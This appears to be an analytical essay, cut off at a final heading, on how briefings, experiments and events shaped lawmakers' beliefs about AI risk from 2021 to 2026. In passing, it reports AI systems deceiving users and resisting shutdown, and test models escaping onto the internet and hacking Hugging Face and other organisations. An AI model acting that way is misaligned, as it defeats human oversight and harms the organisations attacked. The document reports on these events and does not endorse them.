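For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to an online seminar. Some messages offered expert information with fact sheets. Others told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition software, or the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The rest only introduced the think tank and linked to its website.

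Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the seminar or attended it. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%.

These are relative increases, so they may represent very few offices. If the plain introduction went to 2,400 offices and 5% engaged, that would be 120 offices. In groups of the same size, a 28% increase for expert information would mean 154 offices, and a 34% increase for stories would mean 161. The difference would be only seven offices in 2,400, and Schiff and Schiff sensibly treat the two as equally effective.

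On a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff call the stories at least as "persuasive" as expert information. But clicks and sign-ups measure attention, not persuasion.

Messages about ethics worked as well as messages about economic competition, regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage, which fits the idea that members are most open before they have a position to defend. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged much more. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislators with the least information are therefore also the hardest to reach. These comparisons between states are weaker evidence than the comparison between messages, since only the messages were randomly assigned.

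A warning about a distant danger might have attracted fewer clicks. Senninger and Seeberg's *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* lists four kinds of information that earlier research suggested might matter to politicians: public concern, attention from rival parties, news stories and statistics about the problem. Robert Williams's arrest had been in the news, but in 2021 almost none of the four supported a warning about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

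Outside information can also change how legislators talk. Scott studied state legislators who received targeted science communication during the COVID-19 pandemic. They published 67% more social media posts with technical language about COVID than legislators in the comparison group, but 31% fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. Posts are positions taken in public, and a legislator who mentions statistical methods more often does not necessarily understand them.

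### Fifteen minutes on a bill

Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, gained direct access to legislators by becoming an unpaid intern for a veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature. He described the work to Grossmann (2022) in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. In 2015, about 75 of the roughly 100 members of the lower house agreed to meet him. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly picked four for each legislator, who received a short research report on them and about 15 minutes of discussion.

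Zelizer then checked which bills the legislators cosponsored. Briefing a legislator on a bill raised the chance that they cosponsored it by about five percentage points, or one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. Because he chose the bills at random, a legislator's general enthusiasm for veterans cannot explain the difference.

One bill would have exempted the extra classes that student officers take from the limit on a state scholarship. Most legislators would like such a measure, but it cost money and did not pass. A legislator who learned about the bill from Zelizer and signed on had probably cared about veterans for years but not known that it existed. So a briefing can change a legislator's position by explaining what a bill does, without changing any deeper belief.

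In 2016 Zelizer repeated the experiment and tested whether legislators took cues from their colleagues. Legislators there shared offices in pairs they had chosen themselves, and their assistants worked in the same room. He compared the office mates of legislators he had briefed on a bill with those of legislators he had not. Combining both years, he estimated that a briefing raised an office mate's support for the bill by about 60% as much as it raised the briefed legislator's own support.

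Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*, estimated the effect of his second-year briefings at 16.7 points before adjusting for differences between bills and legislators, and at 4.4 points afterwards. A drop that large suggests that the lottery happened to assign more briefings to popular bills or keen legislators. The adjusted estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 12 points, so that year alone can't show that the briefings worked. The adjusted effect on office mates was larger, at 6.4 points, which is odd if they learned about the bills only through the people he briefed. The 60% figure is therefore rough.

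#### When the briefer is an advocate

Zelizer also asked a disabled veteran who led his own interest group to give some of the 2016 briefings. After the same adjustments, the advocate's briefings raised cosponsorship by only 0.7 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts something like this, since a legislator who knows that an advocate always wants a yes will learn little from the advocate's recommendation.

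The experiment only weakly supports that model, though. The gap between Zelizer's effect and the advocate's was 3.7 points, much smaller than its margin of error. Zelizer also did not attend the advocate's meetings, so he could not tell whether the advocate kept to the material or discussed the right bills.

Contact from voters seems to influence legislators more than briefings do. Zelizer compared his results with experiments by Dan Bergan in New Hampshire and Michigan, where interest groups got voters to contact randomly chosen legislators about a bill. That contact made legislators 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, roughly three times the effect of Zelizer's briefings. The bills and outcomes differed, so the comparison is only rough.

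Zelizer expects much smaller effects on issues that legislators have thought about a lot, or where they face pressure from their party. He also thinks briefings might matter less in Congress, where members have more staff to do research for them.

### Advice from a colleague on the committee

Fong studied what happens in Congress when a member becomes a specialist. Most committee appointments follow an election, when much else is changing too, so he looked at members who joined a committee mid-session because someone had died, resigned or moved. He treated the colleagues who had cosponsored a member's bills as the people most likely to take that member's advice.

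After the appointment, those colleagues voted with the new committee member about 3.9 more times per session. They had already agreed on 73% of votes. If the committee's subjects produced 50 votes in a session, a colleague and the new member would have disagreed on 13 or 14 of them before the appointment, and the appointment would have removed more than a quarter of those disagreements. Adding up the cues from all committee members, Fong estimated that cues decide between 5% and 30% of all roll-call votes.

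The effect was larger between members of different parties, partly because members of the same party already voted together so often. Fong also thinks someone from the other party is more likely to know things that a member's usual contacts don't. If so, a Republican and a Democrat who have worked together on other bills could spread a view about AI further than two members of the same party.

Fong's study did not use random assignment, so its results could have other explanations. For example, a new committee member can also do favours, such as adding an ally's amendment to a bill, and may get votes in return. Zelizer's experiments make cue-taking more believable because legislators' office mates were responding to information that he had assigned at random.

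Zelizer also found that legislators take cues from colleagues late in the policymaking process, and that these cues add to other sources of information more than they replace them. Members who have read about AI may therefore have little visible influence on their colleagues until a vote is near.

### Evidence that contradicts a politician's side

Student officers' scholarships don't divide the parties, so Lee's (2021) national survey of local and state policymakers, *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, was a harder test. It presented established expert findings on three policy debates, some of which suited Republicans and others Democrats. Lee compared policymakers who had read a finding with those who had not, and also compared the same people's answers before and after. Policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side.

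This is the American experiment that comes closest to measuring belief. But Lee used a survey, and respondents may give the answer they think the researcher wants or forget the finding as soon as they finish.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after learning them. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, this information had raised the chance that a municipality was sending such letters by 10 percentage points.

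The letters are an unusually easy case because they cost little, they bring in money, no party opposes them, and a mayor can order them alone. A legislator who hears a convincing warning about superintelligence has no comparably easy step to take.

Other experiments have produced much more discouraging results. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues (2019) ran survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians and found that they interpreted information to fit their existing attitudes. More evidence made those attitudes count for more, although the researchers had expected it to overcome the bias. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan asked politicians to justify their conclusions, which made them rely more on their political attitudes and less on the information.

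#### Why the results differ

Both sets of results can be true. Suppose one lawmaker puts some risk at 20% and another puts it at 70%, and after reading the same report they move to 30% and 80%. Under Lee's method, both would count as having followed the evidence, but a researcher who asked them what the report showed would find them as far apart as before.

The politicians also received different kinds of evidence. Lee told politicians what experts had concluded, while the Danish politicians had to interpret information for themselves, so their sympathies could influence their conclusions more. Advanced AI is closer to the Danish case, because experts disagree so widely that a politician can find a qualified person to support almost any view.

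Christensen and Moynihan's result suggests that the setting matters too. A member who has to justify a view to voters or party leaders may fall back on old loyalties. The same facts should do more to change a belief in a private conversation, before the party has a position, than at a televised hearing.

Even a politician with no agenda may handle uncertainty badly. Vivalt and Coville (2020), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that policymakers responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how precise a study's results were. Policymakers with these biases would give too little weight to a warning about AI and would treat a vague forecast as precise.

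The experiments also differ in how soon the researchers looked for an effect:

| Experiment or study | People studied | What the researchers recorded | Time until they recorded it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails about AI, US states | More than 7,300 legislative offices | Clicks, seminar sign-ups and attendance | Weeks at most | Up 28% with expert information, 34% with stories |
| Briefings on bills, a southern state | About 75 legislators in the first year | Cosponsorship | Same session | Up about 5 points |
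| New committee members, US Congress | Colleagues who had cosponsored their bills | Roll-call votes | Rest of the session | 3.9 more shared votes |
| Expert findings, US | Local and state policymakers | Beliefs and preferences | During the survey | Towards the evidence |
| Research on tax letters, Brazil | Mayors | Whether the municipality sent letters | More than a year | Up 10 points |
| Evidence on policy, Denmark | 954 politicians | How they interpreted it | During the survey | Towards their earlier attitudes |

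The long-lasting effect in Brazil was on a policy. A town may keep sending letters because a clerk set up the system, even if the mayor has forgotten the research. So the table contains no evidence about how long a belief lasts.

### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing lawmakers in person about the danger in the UK in September 2024. The briefings had no comparison group. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* giving 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the total, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

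The campaigners asked each parliamentarian to support a short statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to deliver the binding rules it promised for the most powerful AI.

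A parliamentarian can sign this statement without thinking extinction at all likely. The first sentence reports what other people have said, and the last calls on the government to keep a promise. Only the sentence about security commits the signatory to a view of superintelligence, and someone could agree with it because they worry about hackers or dependence on American companies. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, says that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI as well as formal recognition of the threat.

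When the campaigners first tested the statement on MPs and staff, they were told that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get. The number then grew steadily until 40 or 50 people had signed, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. Zelizer similarly found that cues spread between office mates. García Martínez also credits the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, so the briefings were not the only possible cause of the growth.

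García Martínez writes that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to do it. This is probably the best evidence in the record that the briefings changed a factual belief, though it comes from the person who gave them. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, since going home "very aware" would not help. The Brazilian mayors, by contrast, were told about a specific policy they could adopt.

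#### Counting the signatures

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. This figure comes from an assessment co-written by a member of Torchbearer Community who writes as lgonza. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, and the two groups work together. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on the draft. The assessment discloses this and invites criticism.

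The assessment puts ControlAI's conversion rate at about 48.5%, counting only politicians who did not already support the campaign before their meeting and excluding anyone who signed by email or in person before the meeting began. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then, so briefings can account for at most roughly 78 of the 125 signatures. About 47 people must have signed without being persuaded by a briefing. A few of them probably signed because of the more than 10,000 emails that ControlAI's British subscribers sent to politicians, which the assessment estimates produced five to ten signatures. Others may have signed because a colleague had.

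The assessment also puts the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, apparently by dividing all 125 by the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, which is a little over 1,400. Including the 279 seats in the three devolved legislatures lowers the share to about 7%.

The assessment ranks ControlAI's campaign at or near the top for speed when compared with eight other British campaigns. About three staff worked on it, and the issue was new to nearly everyone. The assessment measures speed over the 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which makes the period 20 months. Even over 20 months, ControlAI was faster than the closest comparison, Zero Hour, which gathered about 45 parliamentarians a year for a climate and nature bill. However, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87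 MPs in a year, and ControlAI had only about half as many. The assessment concludes from ControlAI's speed that it deserves more funding, but how quickly a campaign recruits lawmakers shows little about whether they believe its message.

#### Who agrees to a meeting

ControlAI's 48.5% rate and Zelizer's five-point effect measure different things. Zelizer subtracted the cosponsors a bill would have gained without the briefings. ControlAI counted everyone who signed after a meeting, regardless of their prior views.

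An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a campaign invites 1,000 parliamentarians, of whom 150 are already privately worried about AI. Worried members are much more likely to accept, so 80 of them attend a briefing, along with 60 of the others. Afterwards, 64 of the worried attendees and four of the others sign. That makes 68 signatures from 140 briefings, or 48.6%, even though nearly all the signatories were already worried. A campaigner who assumed that half of all 1,000 would sign after a briefing would expect about 500 signatures, but if each group signed at the same rate as its attendees did, the total would be about 177.

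The 68 signatures could also come from a briefing that was very effective with people who had never thought about AI. The record fits either explanation, and both are probably partly true. García Martínez found that a background in computer science, an interest in problems such as the environment, or a child who worked in technology affected how a meeting went more than party did. Those traits would also make someone more likely to accept the invitation.

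Leaving out politicians who already supported the cause removes only part of the problem, because ControlAI could see who had supported the cause but not who was privately worried. Asking politicians for their views before the briefing would have helped. Recording who declined a briefing would have helped too, since reaching about a tenth of Parliament reveals very little about the rest.

The campaign may have been most useful to people who already agreed with it, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying predicts. ControlAI supplied drafts and arguments that a small parliamentary office could not easily produce, and its allies used them.

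### The superintelligence bill

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supported the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, backed it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence, if Parliament passed it.

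On 8 September Sobel introduced a much stronger measure, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI. It would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems in the UK. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would also restrict work that leads up to such systems, create criminal offences with fines or prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. It defines the systems by their ability to damage national security by displacing or evading the human authorities in charge.

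Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The milder statement had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so some people who want binding rules seem not to want a ban, though the letter may also have had less time to collect names.

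The government refused to support the bill, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law but doesn't guarantee the bill any time for debate. Such bills rarely become law without government support. The second reading, when MPs would first debate the bill's principles, was scheduled for 13 November.

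The companies had focused on ministers, who decide government policy. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. As lgonza and the co-author admit, the comparison is lopsided because ministers meet companies as part of their job and ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers. The difference still helps explain how ControlAI could recruit so many parliamentarians without changing the government's position.

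On 19 November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP whom ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names as a supporter, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. But when he spoke to Davies (2026) for *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems, and to an engineer who had left Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence. News of these events, from the summer and autumn of 2026, reached every MP, including those ControlAI had never met, so nobody can tell from the debate or the letter how much of the concern came from the briefings.

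Other MPs had reached a worried position by a different route. The day before the debate, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that the most capable models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". The committee's 11 members, who come from three parties, took evidence from witnesses and identified gaps in the law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or to stop a dangerous one. They gave the subject far more attention than a signature requires, but their report is still a public position negotiated among colleagues, and the same summer's incidents prompted much of it.

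### Belief months after a briefing

None of the studies described here asked lawmakers what they believed about AI months after briefing them on it. Schiff and Schiff measured nothing beyond clicks, ControlAI counted signatures, and Lee asked about other subjects. This gap matters more for a long-range technology risk than for a scholarship bill, which a legislator can cosponsor the week after a briefing. A belief about superintelligence might have to last through several elections before Parliament votes on the subject.

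A campaign could fill part of the gap in the evidence cheaply. It could take the next 140 parliamentarians who accept an invitation, randomly choose 70 to brief now, and brief the other 70 six months later. Just before the second round, an independent researcher would ask all 140, in confidence, how likely they think a catastrophe from AI is by a given date. Because all 140 would have accepted a meeting, differences between willing and unwilling parliamentarians would no longer distort the result, though it would still apply only to those willing to meet.

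A trial of that size could detect a big effect. If 48% of the first group and 15% of the waiting group had signed the statement by then, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The trial could not reliably detect an effect as small as Zelizer's, because detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people in each group, and 860 people is more than half of all MPs and peers. Cue-taking would also make the comparison less clear, since parliamentarians in the waiting group would hear about the briefings from colleagues.

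A study that followed the same people for longer would lose some of them at elections. The Conservative Environment Network, which MPs join by accepting a set of broad environmental principles, had more than 130 Conservative MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 general election. The MPs who lost their seats may still hold the same beliefs, but anyone who wants their successors to share those beliefs has to persuade them from scratch.

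## What lawmakers have believed about AI, 2022 to 2026

There is no confidential survey of how dangerous members of Congress think AI is, so this section relies on surveys of state legislators and local officials and on members' public statements. The evidence runs from the winter before ChatGPT came out to December 2026. By then, AI systems had broken into real companies, and Democrats had won an election partly on distrust of AI.

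### State legislators before ChatGPT

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey on AI to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 (*How New Issues Become Polarized*). They received 129 responses from offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Two of the three researchers had recently sent emails about AI to mostly the same offices as part of an experiment, so some respondents had probably just read one of those emails. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. In some offices, an aide may have filled in the survey.

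The answers showed little sign of a partisan divide. About two-thirds of respondents preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait. Asked to choose between two views, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than likely to be easy to handle, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Some 96% supported the "careful management" of AI, but few people would be likely to oppose that.

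The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a standard statistical test would usually fail to detect a real gap of 10 or 15 points between the parties. So where Jacobson and colleagues report no significant difference, the parties may still have differed moderately.

The parties did disagree about some uses of AI:

| Use of AI | Democrats who thought the risks outweigh the benefits | Republicans who thought so |
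|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Automation of jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties differed most on policing and weapons, which they had argued about long before AI. The gap on jobs could be due to chance in a sample this size. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, while 53% of Republicans preferred looser oversight and another 8% preferred to let industry regulate itself.

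### How AI becomes a party issue

Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with a close reading of AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. They name four things that can divide the parties over a new issue: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who joins the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls under.

Idaho's law shows that how people define a problem can affect how lawmakers vote. In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied it, or replied that the bail system was already unfair. Chaney then dropped the requirement to show that the software was unbiased and argued only that people should be able to see how it worked. The legislature passed that version unanimously.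 A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped to draft the bill, so a vote for it was a very weak sign of worry about AI.

In Illinois, support depended more on the kind of rule. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it included no means of enforcement.

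Colorado passed two AI laws a year apart after hearing from different groups. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for large exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, a stricter bill temporarily stopped police and public schools from buying more facial recognition software. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a maker of such software. Republicans split, and the bill became law.

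The 2022 bill also shows why the policy area matters. Because it covered schools as well as the police, it didn't become another argument about policing. Similarly, some Idaho legislators who had opposed the court software bill became interested after a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in its health programme, which made the bill about how the state used software. Jacobson and colleagues call this search for a more favourable policy area "subsystem shopping".

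They think agreement narrowed because AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed views, AI companies coordinated their lobbying more, and legislators moved from mild rules to stricter ones. The early agreement may also have been shallower than it looked. A Republican could support a law requiring notice because it cost little and implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, while a Democrat could support the same law as a first step towards stronger regulation.

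This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on four cases, all bills that passed, and Colorado's two bills differed in many ways besides their witnesses. The researchers' own survey and cases stop in 2022, so they don't measure the later narrowing. For that, the paper relies on other research and on signs such as Vice President JD Vance telling a 2025 summit that he had not come "to talk about AI safety".

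### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put the same questions to elected officials of counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. They received 524 complete responses in the first year and 504 in the second. The respondents were different people each year, so the results show how local officials' views changed as a group, but not whether any individual's views changed.

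| View among local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

By these percentages, the gap between the parties on regulation halved, from 32 points to 16. But when the researchers fitted a statistical model to the full range of answers and adjusted for the study's many comparisons, they could not rule out that both parties had moved by the same amount.

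Officials' support for regulation rose much more than their expectations of harm from AI in the coming decades. Hatz and colleagues asked about more than a dozen possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, and none of the answers showed a statistically significant change. In the two years combined, 83% of officials expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 53% a weaker democracy, while 62% expected more innovation. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about these effects but disagreed about what government should do.

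One explanation is that officials already expected AI to cause harm and decided it was time to act because of ChatGPT. If so, their positions changed but their beliefs about the harm mostly didn't. However, each official answered only a random selection of the questions about effects, so the survey could have missed small changes in belief.

The question about 2100 is the exception, and it comes closest of any in these surveys to measuring a belief about a long-range technology risk. Opinion went from evenly split to more than two to one negative in a single year. This result needs some caution because the question was also part of an experiment within the survey, and what some officials saw beforehand may have affected their answers. A "negative" effect could also mean anything from dull jobs to human extinction.

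Just over half of the officials said they would not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. They therefore had little reason to study the subject they were giving opinions on. Beliefs formed this way can shift by 20 points in a year, and could presumably shift back as quickly.

### From licences to a moratorium

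In 2023, senators from both parties were discussing licences for powerful AI models. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described a dramatic swing towards little or no regulation. By then, Republicans had won the White House and both chambers, and company leaders were telling Congress that strict rules would give China the lead.

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee then rewrote the provision so that states wanting certain federal broadband money would have to accept the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from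 the bill.

These two votes, less than six weeks apart, are almost no evidence of whether members thought AI was dangerous. A senator could vote to remove the moratorium out of fear of AI, out of respect for states' powers, or for a purely local reason. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, for example, wanted to protect a state law against using AI to copy musicians' voices.

### Scoring every member's statements

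An online post from January 2026 used AI models to score every member's public statements on how seriously they took human-level AI, how worried they were about human extinction, and how much they saw AI as a race with China.

The 151 members without substantial quotations made up more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members seemed to take human-level AI seriously. The write-up names 21, split almost evenly by party: ten Republicans, ten Democrats, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats.

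Party made more difference to what they feared. According to the write-up's labels, ten of the 11 on the Democratic side had at least some concern about AI safety, but only four of the ten Republicans did. Most of the other Republicans worried mainly about losing to China.

The labels are often unreliable, though. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone who had never heard of human-level AI could say. Dan Crenshaw of Texas is there because he recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, but that shows only that Crenshaw was curious in 2023. Bruce Westerman of Arkansas said humankind might have been better off if AI had never been discovered, but that it was now a race. The write-up classifies him as mostly concerned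 with the race, though his remark is one of the gloomiest on the list.

A lawmaker can also score high on concern without thinking the danger is likely. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, argued that even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction was too big to ignore. Someone who put the chance at one in three might have scored no higher on concern.

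Members who talk more about AI have more chances to say something memorable about it, so the method partly measures how much they talk about it. It also mixes statements made years apart. Its creator spot-checked the results, found them reasonable and admitted that the scores were noisy. It would have been more convincing to have several people rate a random sample of members without seeing the models' scores.

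It can also miss people. In April 2026 Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who is not among the 21, asked a panel of experts whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Crane may have become worried since January, or he may have worried privately for years.

The collection is more useful for finding members who explain their views. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, said that he had become much more worried over the previous five years. He reasoned that evolution had produced many living things that survive by deception, and that AI systems might develop in a similar way. This is still a public statement, but unlike most members' statements, it includes when, how and why his view changed.

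### The spring of 2026

Crane was speaking on 16 April at a House subcommittee's AI roundtable of members, company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on the website of Rep. Dave Min, describes a wide range of worries. One Republican asked about pornographic fakes, and another feared that an AI system might refuse to let American forces fire. A Democrat raised AI's energy use. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, praised AI's promise for medicine but said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards. Burlison compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

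Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered Crane's question by telling the members that he didn't think AI would kill them, but that the government should pay for much more safety research. A lawmaker could take either reassurance or a reason for caution from that answer.

In April, 11% of people on Capitol Hill surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass* thought Congress was likely to pass a federal framework for AI before the end of the year, compared with 48% for the farm bill. Republicans were more hopeful (18%) than Democrats (5%). In early December, with a month of that Congress left, the pessimists looked right.

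The White House proposed a national framework in March, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that it was exposing disagreements among Republicans. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a national AI law that would override state ones before he found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had moved her.

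Trahan named a specific event, which makes this one of the clearest links in the record between new evidence and a lawmaker's position. Her belief about the danger may have changed too. But she could have long believed that AI was dangerous, and decided after Mythos that a compromise now was better than a stronger bill later.

The resulting draft, the Great American AI Act, covered much more than catastrophic risk, including the workforce and education. By June, groups representing industry, labour and civil society opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

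### What the advisers thought

While members were arguing over the draft, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) were asking people who advise the government much longer-range questions. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, they surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and experts between 30 April and 15 July. Most (87%) had worked for the US government, including in Congress, and more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People like these brief lawmakers, but their answers cannot be taken as lawmakers' own views.

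Sixty-three percent of respondents expected systems like human-level AI to arrive by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. They expected superintelligence about five years after that. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%.

But only one in four of the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more, while 87% put the chance of AI escaping control that high. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62% gave loss of control a chance of 10% or more but catastrophe a chance below 10%. A lawmaker who takes "a third chance of losing control" to mean a third chance of the end of the world has misunderstood most of these experts.

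The survey's wording covers very different events. An AI system that escapes from a test and is active on the internet for a few days has operated outside human control, and OpenAI announced such a case less than a week after the survey closed. Some respondents probably had events like that in mind, and others a permanent takeover.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that the timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, the best available check on accuracy. The match is weaker than it sounds because one of their two comparisons is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which may be easier to achieve than the systems the officials had in mind. The survey also received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That may have affected which questions people were asked and who agreed to answer, though it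 doesn't make the answers false.

Lawmakers and experts can be compared directly only on easier questions, such as whether to regulate AI. AI researchers broadly support regulation, according to surveys that Hatz and colleagues cite, and so did most local officials by 2023. Jacobson and colleagues copied many of their questions from an earlier study of the public and experts so that others could compare the answers. AI researchers have given numerical estimates of the probability of disaster, but members of Congress almost never do.

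### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had hacked outside organisations during tests.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of a framework the two had already been developing. Two days is too short a time to negotiate a national framework, so the bill probably did not begin as a response to the break-in, despite the timing.

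Officials responded to the break-in itself in August. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, and Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They asked for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath, and suggested that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine". Their letter also discussed layoffs but didn't mention superintelligence or extinction.

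None of the 19 signatories was among the 21 members the January scoring had picked out. The break-in may have brought new people into the subject, or the scoring may have missed members who were already interested. Who signed may also have depended partly on whom Greg Casar could reach, and not just on who was worried, since he leads the House's progressive caucus and many of the signatories belong to it.

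The letter contains both definitions of the problem that Jacobson and colleagues would expect to produce different politics. An AI model hacking a company is a new kind of event. Neither party has a settled view on it, and Republicans and Democrats investigated it together. For a century, the parties have disagreed about mass layoffs by rich companies.

### The warnings of September

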